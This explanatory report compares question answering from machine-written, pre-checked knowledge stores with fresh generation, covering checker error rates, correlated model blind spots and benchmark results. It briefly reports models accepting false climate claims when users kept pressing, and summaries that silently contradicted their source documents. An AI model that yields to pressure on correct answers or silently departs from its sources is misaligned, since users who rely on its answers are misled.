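# Answering from machine-built, pre-checked knowledge stores or generating answers afresh

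## Two ways for a machine to answer a question

Most programs that answer questions in everyday language now run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Such a program can answer a question in two ways. In fresh generation, it composes the answer when the question arrives, using what the model learned in training and whatever the program looks up at that point. Alternatively, it can consult a store, which is a lasting body of claims that machines wrote earlier. Examples of stores include an encyclopedia written by a language model, a machine-built knowledge graph, which holds facts in a fixed form such as (Paris, capital of, France), and a library of machine-written formal proofs.

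A store divides the work between build time, when machines write and sometimes check the store, and query time, when somebody asks a question. Fresh generation does everything at query time. A store is attractive because it allows more time for checking. A program with a week to write a page can compare sources and pass the draft to a second model or a person, while a program with a user waiting usually can't. How much this checking helps is a separate question. A store doesn't have to be checked to count as one, and many never have been.

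### One question, five arrangements

In *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, a paper from Apple, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the question "Can my dog have honey?" to illustrate how people ask for the same thing in different words.

The simplest arrangement sends the question only to a language model. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats until the reply is complete. Its only source of knowledge is its weights, typically billions of numbers adjusted during training. The weights retain some trace of discussions of dogs and honey in the training text. But the model has no entry on honey to look up, its reply comes without sources, and its weights contain nothing about events after training ended.

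Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from source documents at query time and has a model write an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and used a network to turn each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that are close together. The system turns the question into a vector too, finds the nearest passages and gives them to the model along with the question. In the honey case, the passages might be paragraphs from a veterinary site. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), today's basic version just pastes the passages into the model's input. An "agentic" version uses tools such as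 web search and database queries.

A model still draws on its own memory when it retrieves documents. On one set of real search questions, the 2020 system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. So even a RAG answer mixes the model's memory with retrieved text, and the reader can't easily tell which words came from the documents.

In both of these cases, people wrote all or most of the underlying text. In a compiled wiki, a language model writes linked pages from source documents at build time, and a model reads those pages at query time. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Tencent. For each batch of documents, the system finds the existing pages relevant to the new material, writes updates with links and source references, and validates the result. At query time, an agent (a model that works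 in a loop, using tools) searches the wiki, reads pages and follows links until it has enough to answer, making up to 15 tool calls. In one example, the question is which of two films, *The Gamecock* or *Monster A Go-Go*, has the older director. A search for passages similar to the question may find both films but miss the birth dates, which are in the directors' biographies. The agent can reach those biographies by following links.

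To answer the question about the dog, the agent might open a page on foods, follow a link to one on honey, and then write its reply. A machine now writes twice between the vet's text and the user, where RAG wrote only once, and any error in the compiled page remains there for every later question. Ming and colleagues found many errors in newly compiled pages. Links to pages that don't exist made up between 29% and 64% of the errors they detected, depending on the documents, and malformed source references another 19% to 29%. They also found facts that no source supported and pages that contradicted one another. Much the same applies to a model that reads a knowledge graph, which contains triples instead of pages.

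A system can also return a stored answer unchanged. Singh and colleagues describe a collection of such answers. Engineers mine past logs for frequent questions, and a larger model, a human reviewer or both prepare a good answer to each. When somebody later types "What's the word on my dog having honey?", the system looks for the nearest stored question. If the two are similar enough, it returns the prepared answer without using a model to compose anything.

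An earlier project did this on a much larger scale. In *PAQ*, Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021) used models to generate 279 million questions with answers from Wikipedia. A second question-answering system then attempted each question without seeing the source passage, and the roughly 65 million pairs where the two answers matched were kept. The companion program, RePAQ, finds the stored question closest to the user's and returns its answer, at over a thousand questions a second in its fastest form. This method is rigid because it can only return the stored answer. For example, one stored question asks for the last year astronauts landed on the moon, and its answer is 1972. Someone who asks when anyone was last on the moon may have wanted "December 1972", but a lookup can't add the month.

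Mixed systems generate an answer when the store has no entry. In the tiered design that Singh and colleagues describe, a question that matches no prepared answer goes to a cache of recent replies and then, if the cache has no match, to a live system that searches and composes an answer. The plain honey question gets the prepared answer, while a question about honey for a diabetic dog recovering from surgery probably goes to the live system. The two replies look alike unless the interface marks the difference. RePAQ could also pass a question to a slower, more accurate model when its best match looked weak. The pair was more accurate than the slower model alone and twice as fast.

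The same collection can be used in more than one way. GitHub Next's *WikiKB*, a tool that keeps a knowledge base in a software project's wiki, by default sends the relevant entries to a model, which writes an answer from them, but a command-line option gives the user the entries themselves. For a similar reason, Cochran (2026) warns in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* that "wiki" and "RAG" each refer to a family of systems. An agent may browse a wiki page by page, or the system may load the whole wiki into the model's input at once, and the two methods can differ considerably in their costs and errors.

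### Where the idea comes from

Doing the hard work before anyone asks a question is a much older idea than language models. For the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, engineers interviewed specialists and wrote what they learned as if-then rules, which a program applied to each new case. Logicians later developed knowledge compilation, in which a program translates a set of logical formulas once, perhaps very slowly, into a form that makes later questions quick to answer. Databases use a simpler version called a materialized view, which stores a query's result on disk so that the database doesn't have to compute it again. The database has to refresh the stored result when the underlying tables change.

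In each case, people or conventional programs working on tidy data had to supply the contents. Language models can write entries from ordinary prose. *QA Is the New KR* (2022) proposed treating machine-generated question-answer pairs as a knowledge base, with relations between entries so that a program could chain several facts together, which PAQ's separate pairs didn't allow.

The idea reached a wide public in April 2026, when the prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) described it in *LLM Wiki*, a short text meant for pasting into a coding agent. He complained that with RAG the model is "rediscovering knowledge from scratch on every question", and he wanted the knowledge "compiled once and then kept current". When the user adds a source, the model writes a summary and revises the ten or fifteen wiki pages that the source touches. From time to time, the user asks the model to check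 the whole wiki for contradictions and outdated claims. The only precursor Karpathy names is the Memex, Vannevar Bush's 1945 design for a private library with trails linking its documents. Bush did not solve the problem of who would maintain the library, and Karpathy thinks language models can now do so at almost no cost.

That last part looks optimistic. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, the technology journalist Casey Newton recounts how instructions and code for such wikis spread across the web within hours, and how he built his own, now more than 1,440 pages, from his newsletter's archive and a daily selection of news. Newton, who is only one user and had been using his wiki for about a month, calls it the most useful thing he tried all year for desk work, but he also reports almost constant maintenance, with pages that grow too long and scripts that stop running.

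### What counts as a store

A search index is not a store, because it contains no claims of its own. The index that Lewis and Perez's team built in 2020 only locates passages that people wrote. Most large stores are indexed, which is perhaps why people confuse the two. A human-written encyclopedia meets every part of the definition except machine authorship. This report leaves it out because of the report's subject, not because of the encyclopedia's quality, and the distinction is less clear when human editors draft with a model's help.

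Caches of past replies are harder to distinguish from knowledge stores, because machines also write the replies and use them to answer later questions. But a reply enters a cache because somebody happened to ask a question, without anyone deciding it was worth keeping, and it drops out when it expires or space runs short. In the tiered design, the prepared answers are a store and the recent replies are a cache.

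Both can go wrong at the matching step, by returning a correct stored answer to a different question. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) give the example of a customer who asks how to pause a subscription. The question's vector is very close to that of a question about how to cancel it, but the right answers differ. On two public benchmarks, a loose similarity threshold led to a wrong answer on 11% to 34% of requests. Xin and Abouelseoud consider those rates overstated, because a human check found many doubtful labels in the benchmarks.

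The same text can be a store in one system and a training set in another, depending on when the machine uses it. Lewis and colleagues used PAQ's 65 million pairs both ways. Their RePAQ system looked the pairs up at query time. They also trained a language model on the pairs and had it answer without looking them up. That model had not memorised all the pairs, and it trailed RePAQ by over 15%.

A model's weights fall outside the definition of a store because they don't hold separate claims, meaning single statements that can each be true or false. Nobody can find one statement in the weights, check it and delete it. An answer from weights alone is therefore fresh generation, even though weights last, are produced by a machine process and contribute to every answer. The PAQ paper does call its trained model a kind of knowledge base. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) presents something close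 to the hardest case for this definition. It trains a detachable memory module so that a model predicts what it would have predicted with the retrieved documents in front of it. The module holds knowledge that a system once looked up, but it contributes an adjustment to the scores of possible next tokens, which gives a checker no statement to pass or reject. The adjustment can also spoil answers that the model had right, though it spoils 21% fewer than an older kind of memory module does.

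An agent's notes to itself can belong to either method. Notes that vanish when the task ends are part of composing that one answer. If the notes persist and the agent uses them to answer a later question, they are a store, though usually one that nobody has checked. GitHub Next calls the knowledge that agents pick up passively "haphazard and opaque" and offers a deliberately curated wiki instead. Even a curated wiki can include answers generated in seconds, since Karpathy recommends filing good answers back into the wiki as new pages.

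### From a correct page to a wrong answer

Unless the system returns stored text unchanged, a model still reads the store and writes the reply, so errors can enter after a page has been checked. Suppose a vet has approved a page that says a healthy adult dog can have a little honey but a puppy should have none. A model using that page could still tell a puppy's owner, "Yes, dogs can have honey," which would be wrong.

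*Beyond Alternative Text* (Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer, 2026) describes a system for blind readers of scientific papers. A large model works through a paper once and records descriptions, data and numerical facts, and a small model on an ordinary laptop later answers questions from those records. For the paper on the first detection of gravitational waves, the record correctly put the black holes' velocity on a graph's left axis and their separation on the right, but a small model with that record in its input swapped them. When asked which of two detectors had picked up the signal first, other models named the wrong one, and one of them contradicted evidence it had just quoted. The software rejects any answer containing a number absent from the question and the records, but this check doesn't catch swapped axes because they introduce no new number.

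The trial covered only two papers and used models with fewer than two billion parameters (weights), so it gives examples but no failure rate. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a small model named Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List* even though it had been given the right passage. Larger models do better but still make errors. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, gave three models the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions and used other models to judge the answers. The weakest model contradicted the passages, or added clinical claims they didn't support, in 6% to 7% of answers. A model with 397 billion parameters did so in 1% to 4%, depending on its instructions, and a much smaller model did nearly as well.

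Besides misreading a page, a model may depart from it because the page conflicts with what the model learned in training. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what the model had learned in one and conflicted with it in the other. They asked 22 versions of various models for summaries. Every model trained to be helpful and safe summarised the conflicting document less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, and some summaries asserted the opposite of the document without signalling the change. Many of the conflicting claims were false, so a reader might welcome the interference. But a store is most valuable where it holds something the model lacks or has wrong, and there the same tendency would make answers less faithful to the checked entry. The experiment tested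 summaries, not answers drawn from a store, so applying its results to stores is an inference, though not a distant one.

Newton has his own remedy. Before he repeats anything from his wiki on a podcast, he opens the original articles.

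## What it means for a stored claim to be verified

When Newton opens the original article before repeating a claim from his wiki on a podcast, he is checking that the claim matches its source. People call this verification, but they also use the word for at least three other checks. A claim can pass any one of these checks and still be false or misleading.

### Four kinds of check

In Newton's kind of check, a person or a model reads a claim next to the passage it cites and decides whether the passage supports it. This catches invented facts and careless citations, but it doesn't test the passage itself. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Suppose an old pet-care leaflet says that honey is safe for dogs of any age. A wiki page that repeats this accurately will pass the check, and a puppy's owner who relies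 on it will get bad advice.

The checker can also look for evidence that the writer didn't use, such as by searching the web. This can expose a bad source, provided the other pages didn't copy from it. It works less well when the evidence is about something other than the claim's subject. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) asked a small model for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa. The model soon drifted into the career of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, and at least two thirds of its claims had support on the web even though they were true of someone else. The result also depends on where the checker looks. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, they could confirm only two fifths of the claims that a web search had supported. A failure to confirm a claim is therefore weak evidence that it is false.

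A consistency check compares the store's entries with one another. It needs no outside evidence, because if two entries contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which. It misses errors that are consistent with the other entries. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two statements, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both contradicts itself, but a model that accepts only the second is consistent and still wrong. Compiled wikis seem especially prone to such errors. If a model revises the ten or fifteen pages that a new source affects, as Karpathy proposes, a single misreading can put the same mistake on all of them.

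A program can check that a claim follows from others by fixed rules. The strictest version is the kernel of a proof assistant, the small part that accepts or rejects every proof. It rejects invalid steps even when they look plausible. But the check doesn't establish that the premises are true. From "all mammals give birth to live young" and "the platypus is a mammal", a program can correctly derive that the platypus gives birth to live young, even though it lays eggs.

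Looser rules test only the form of an entry. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, describe their company's product, which turns conversations into records with required fields. In their example, a user tried the database Postgres, found it too slow and switched to Redis. The software can reject a record that names no database, but a record that named Postgres as the database in use would have every field filled and still be wrong. The product also uses a model to judge what it extracts, so it still relies on the fallible judgement that the rules were supposed to replace.

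### The arithmetic of a checker

Outside formal proof, then, most checks depend on a person or model who sometimes gets it wrong. Three numbers determine how much such a checker improves a store. Let *e* be the share of the writer's claims that are false, *s* the share of those false claims that the checker catches, and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. False claims make up *e*(1 − *s*) of the original total after the check, and true ones make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). The residual error, the share of false claims among those that passed, is therefore:

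residual error = *e*(1 − *s*) / [*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

If the writer produces 1,000 claims with *e* = 10%, *s* = 80% and *f* = 5%, 100 are false and 900 are true. The checker rejects 80 of the false claims and 45 of the true ones. The store keeps the other 875 claims, or 87.5% of what the writer produced, and 20 of them (about 2.3%) are false. Of the 125 rejected claims, 45 are true, so deleting all of them wastes a fair amount of good material.

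The residual error depends on the writer as well as the checker. With a writer who is wrong 30% of the time, the same checker leaves an error rate of 8.3%. So a reader who knows only that a store was checked knows little about how accurate it is.

Now add a second checker with the same *s* and *f*. If its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it catches 80% of the 20 false claims that remain, leaving four, and the residual error falls to about 0.5%. If it has the same blind spots and makes the same mistakes, it passes exactly what the first one passed, and the store has paid for two checks and gained nothing. (If it shares the blind spots but wrongly rejects different true claims, the residual error actually rises slightly, to 2.4%.)

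Real pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett and colleagues give the formula. If two checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their mistakes have correlation ρ, then both miss the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The correlation ρ is 0 when mistakes are independent and 1 when they are identical. In tests of 15 open models on true and false statements, the average correlation between pairs of models was about 0.25, after adjusting for their tendency to answer yes. In the example, each checker misses 20% of false claims, so with a correlation of 0.25 both would miss the same 8% of false claims, twice the 4% expected if their mistakes were independent.

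An answer often rests on several stored claims, and each added claim raises the chance of at least one error. If each claim still has a 2.3% chance of being false after checking, and errors are independent, an answer that uses ten claims has a chance of 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about one in five, of including at least one false claim.

| Checks on 1,000 claims | False claims kept | True claims kept | Residual error | Chance of an error in ten claims |
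|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% | 65% |
| One checker | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | 21% |
| Two, with identical mistakes | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | 21% |
| Two, missing false claims with correlation 0.25 | 8 | 812 | 1.0% | 9% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 4 | 812 | 0.5% | 5% |

Errors in real text are not quite independent. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) put 3,135 questions about politics and current events to four leading models of May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 made about 17 checkable claims per answer, of which 4.3% were false. If errors were independent, about 53% of its answers would have contained at least one false claim. The actual figure was 41%, presumably because errors cluster in some answers and answers differ in length. For GPT-5.5, with 0.85% of claims false, the estimate is 11% and the actual figure is 9%. Assuming independence slightly overestimates the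 share of answers with errors, but gives roughly the right magnitude.

### Do models share blind spots?

The value of *s* depends on the errors as well as the checker. A model that catches 80% of errors planted by a researcher may catch far fewer of the errors that another model makes naturally, if the two models share a misconception. A good deal of recent evidence suggests that this happens.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better models may not be more independent checkers. On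 a benchmark of Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

Those tests relied on what models remembered. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same problem even when models had everything they needed on the page. It tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to the first kind of check. Together, the nine models supplied about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The items were unusually hard, and people disagreed about many of them, so a unanimous verdict on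 a plain factual claim probably deserves more trust than that.

The most direct evidence on a model checking its own work comes from a narrow field, questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered such questions and then judged their own answers in a fresh session. They accepted 71% of the wrong ones. In the formula, *s* was therefore 29%, and with *e* and *f* as before the residual error would be 7.7%, hardly better than with no check. This was partly general leniency, but when each model also judged the others' wrong answers, without knowing who had written them, all six were more likely to accept their own. Hiding the first answer and asking the question again didn't help much, because in 79% of cases the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it.

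Gorbett and colleagues found that having a different company's model do the checking lowers the correlation between errors but barely changes how often both models accept the same false claim. When they used a simple classifier to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another classifier, the order reversed. The accuracy of the two checkers matters more than whether they are related. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with planted errors in software and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model caught 56.7%. Song notes that two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well, so the gain may come from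 using a better model. The study is also small, and its single author could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

Having a model check claims it generated can sometimes help, because it may recognise a correct answer that it can't yet produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found this in eight open models they trained on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. But when they retrained the models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one as correct if asked. A checker that works from memory could therefore pass an outdated entry.

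Estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models can also make a large panel look safer than it is, because they can understate how often all the models are wrong, and voting can't correct those errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that such estimates of the share of open-ended questions every model got wrong were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

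### Agreement with people

To estimate *s* and *f*, researchers usually compare a model's verdicts with human ones. Amatya and colleagues did this for VeriScore, a program that splits a text into claims and tests each against ten web search results. Two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims without seeing the program's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims, and the program matched them on 84% of those. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. On this evidence, a store built with such a checker would have a residual error near 3%, and about a third of its rejections would be mistaken, very close to the worked example. But the 97% applies only to claims on which the two researchers agreed, and the disputed ones are presumably harder.

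Claims about news are harder to judge. Wilde and colleagues had experts with fact-checking experience judge claims from models' answers, and agreement among the experts was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and it is unclear how many states would have to say so for that to be true. The model checker matched the final human labels only moderately well, and it too rejected more claims than it should have. But senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 of the rejections that the experts had overruled and found that the model was right or had identified a real ambiguity in 60% of them.

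Human labels are an imperfect standard. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that 6.7% had the wrong human label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the score of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 72.7 to 85.4 out of 100. The correction somewhat favours models, because the researchers reread only examples on which at least one of four models had disagreed with the human label, so they would have missed any mistake shared by the human and all four models.

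Even specialists can check claims badly on their own. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level experts to check research reports in their own fields, with claims whose answers were known hidden among the rest. The experts got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so the figure is close to a measurement of *s*, and it is well below the 80% in the worked example. The same experts then acted as auditors. When a model's verdict differed from the recorded one, the model had to submit evidence, and the expert decided which case was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. This seems a good reason for a store to keep the grounds with each verdict, so that a later checker can challenge them.

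Some errors are also harder to catch than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on flawed chains of reasoning, and the models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. A checker with high average accuracy could still miss an omission, such as the honey page's failure to mention puppies.

### Checking every entry or auditing a sample

The discussion so far assumes that the checker sees every claim. Many projects instead check a random sample, which takes far less work but only estimates the store's overall error rate. Suppose an auditor draws 300 claims from a store of a million and finds seven false. The estimated error rate is 2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 5%. The store then probably contains about 23,000 false claims, of which the auditor has identified seven. The estimate helps a user decide how far to trust the store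 in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular entry is false.

The auditor also makes mistakes, and when few stored claims are false, these can outnumber the real errors it finds. In the worked example, 2.3% of the claims in the store are false. Suppose a new checker audits that store, and it also catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, it will report that 6.7% of the claims are false, nearly three times the real figure, and most of those reports will be false alarms. If the auditor is the original checker and gives the same verdicts as before, it will report no errors. An audit is informative only if the auditor is better than the checker who filled the store, or if the auditor's own mistakes have been measured and corrected for. In *LLMpedia*, for example, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had a person review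 129 verdicts of the model that judged their machine-written encyclopedia.

A project can also combine the two methods by having experts check the claims where errors would do most harm. Huang and colleagues chose claims for their experts by importance and risk. This finds more of the serious errors, but the auditor must reweight the share of errors among the selected claims to estimate the share in the whole store.

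### Errors that arise after the check

None of these checks covers errors at query time, when the system may look up the wrong entry or misread the right one. In the Zanzibar study, 1% to 4% of the largest model's answers were unfaithful. For an answer that rests on a single stored claim, that is about as large as the 2.3% residual error in the example. A second independent checker would cut the error in the store to 0.5% but would not reduce misreading.

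## How fresh answers are made and checked

A program that generates answers afresh has no earlier build stage in which to check them, so any checking has to happen while the user waits. The checks it can run in that time depend on how it puts the answer together.

### From question to answer

Suppose a dog's owner asks an assistant with web search, "Can he have honey? He's diabetic and had surgery on Monday." "He" is of little use as a search term, so the model first rewrites the question as queries, such as "honey diabetic dog" and "dog diet after surgery". If it leaves out the diabetes, it will end up answering a different question.

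The search then ranks pages or passages. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. BM25, a word-matching formula, scores a passage by the query words it contains. Rare words add more to the score, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula adjusts for the passage's length. The other method compares vectors that represent the query and the passage, so a query about honey can find a passage about sugar that never mentions honey. Many systems use both methods.

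The program fetches the top results and selects the passages that look most relevant. In the mathematical form of RAG, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a weighted average over the retrieved passages *d*:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *d*) · P(*d* | *x*)

Suppose the search gives a weight of 0.7 to a page on diabetic dogs and 0.3 to a general page on honey. The model would answer "no" with probability 0.9 given the diabetes page and 0.2 given the general page. Overall, it answers "no" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. In practice, most programs put the question and all the passages into a single input and leave the weighing to the model.

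A system that works as an agent reads what it has found and decides whether to search again. In *LongSearchEval* (October 2026), a benchmark of long web searches, models averaged 9 to 22 searches per run and read 4,800 to 48,000 characters of text.

Finally, the model drafts the answer and attaches links. Each link implies that the page supports the sentence next to it, but the model can link to a page that doesn't, even when the sentence is true. More links don't mean a better answer. In *LongSearchEval*, Grok-4.20 supplied the most links, about 14 per run, but wasn't the most accurate. Some systems then have a model check the draft, but the user usually can't tell whether that happened.

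### Asking the same question twice

In the example above, a program that picks its words according to their probabilities would output "no" about seven times in ten and something else the rest of the time. Search adds more variation, because results change from day to day and rewording the query can bring up different pages.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured this variation without the complication of search. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and sometimes in the right answer. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question.

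The usual score is the share of single tries that are right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that four tries drawn from the six at each question are all right. If *c* of the six are right, this chance is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% by the usual measure but 5/15, or 33%, by this one. A model is consistent on a whole family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four for each question.

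The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on whole families. The table below gives results for a few models. Its middle three columns divide questions by what happens over four tries and add up to 100%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all four times | Sometimes right | Wrong all four times | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
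| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% | 18.6% |

If a model is right 97.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 70% chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better because its errors keep falling on the same few questions. The small Flash-Lite model is much less predictable, and on nearly a third of questions it is right on some tries and wrong on others.

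Small changes to a question matter even for strong models. When one of the top 12 models failed any of the four questions in a family of similar questions, it failed only one of them 61% to 85% of the time. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Testing an assistant with one version of a question therefore gives limited evidence of how it will handle another.

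These rates are probably worse than most users would see, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On text-only families, the top nine models were consistent 83% to 97% of the time. Refusals also count as failures, and without them Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on families.

In a conversation, the user's replies can also change the answer. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) summarises an experiment from a November report by UNESCO and University College London. Researchers got correct answers about the climate from 15 models, then disputed those answers. When the researchers kept pressing, every model eventually accepted a false claim, though not on every question.

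Fresh answers are hard to vouch for because a checker's approval covers only the answer they saw, and the next person to ask may get a different one. When a system returns a stored answer unchanged, everyone who asks gets the text that the checker saw.

### Checking while the user waits

One check is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. This works best for models whose errors vary. GPT-6.2 Astra failed at least one of four tries on 2.5% of questions, but it failed all four on 2.1% of questions, and there a comparison would reveal a problem only if the wrong answers differed. Rewording the question between tries might catch more errors, because the failures in a family of questions often came from just one wording. This is only an inference, since some of the rewordings in the experiment changed the right answer.

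A program can also let the model think for longer before it answers. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high, the share of families it got entirely right rose from 63% to 81%. The gain was much larger on mathematical and rule-following tasks (55% to 98%) than on visual ones (67% to 70%). But Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting.

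Another option is to have a second model check each claim in the draft against the retrieved passages. A store can run the same check at build time, with the same weaknesses, but at answer time speed and cost favour a small checker. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that one group of eight such models detected invented content with 64% to 92% accuracy on 200 dialogue items. One model, Jev, tied for first on those items but came last on 200 general items, with 71%. A checker that does well on one kind of text may do poorly on another.

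The checker can also run its own searches. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), web results helped five Qwen3 models find and correct factual errors, but the stronger models gained little. A second model also doesn't help much with a question that nearly every model gets wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models got one spatial question wrong, and 78 of the 108 tries across all 18 models failed.

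If a check fails or the model is unsure, the system can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a test that measures this with 3,000 private questions, which models answer from memory. It scores accuracy and hallucination (stating something false as fact) separately. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model's 4.2% was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. As originally defined, the hallucination rate excludes the questions a model gets right and is the share of the remainder that it answers wrongly instead of declining. On that definition, Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most 2.3% of all the questions wrongly (4.2% of the 55% or less that it did not get right).

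Other models have abstained much less. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly in April 2026 and said it was unsure on 12.9%. It was presumably wrong on the remaining 27%. Abstaining takes little effort, but it leaves the user without an answer.

The other checks cost more. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The heaviest reader in *LongSearchEval* took in 48,000 characters, or about 12,000 tokens, which would cost about 10 cents to read once at that price. If the answer makes 17 claims, the average that Wilde and colleagues counted for Claude Opus 4.7, rereading everything for each claim costs about $1.60. Input that the provider has kept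 from a previous request costs only $0.40 per million tokens, which cuts the total to about 17 cents, not counting the checker's own thinking and output.

A program can make several tries at once, so repetition costs money but adds little delay. Checking a finished draft always adds delay because the check can't start until the draft exists, and any correction adds more.

### How often fresh answers are wrong

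Published error rates run from under 1% to about 30%, mostly because researchers ask different questions and count different things.

The clearest comparison of answers with and without search is more than a year old. In August 2025, OpenAI published the share of false claims in GPT-5's long factual answers. Across three tests, 0.7% to 1.0% of the thinking version's claims were false with web browsing, compared with 1.1% to 3.7% without it. Browsing helped most on FActScore, a test that splits biographies into single claims and checks each one, where it cut the rate from 3.7% to 1.0%.

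Questions from real users seem to be harder. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the same model's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The 4.5% is more than four times the rate on any of the three tests, and OpenAI had good reason to report a low rate.

Models also scored higher with search than from memory on Google's FACTS tests, from December 2025. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* gives GPT-5's scores as 77.7% with search and 55.8% from memory, and Gemini 3 Pro's as 83.8% and 76.4%. But the two tests used different questions, so the gap is not purely the effect of searching. Models can also answer wrongly when they have the right document. When Gemini 3 Pro had to answer from a long document supplied with the question, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025)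 put its accuracy at 69.0%.

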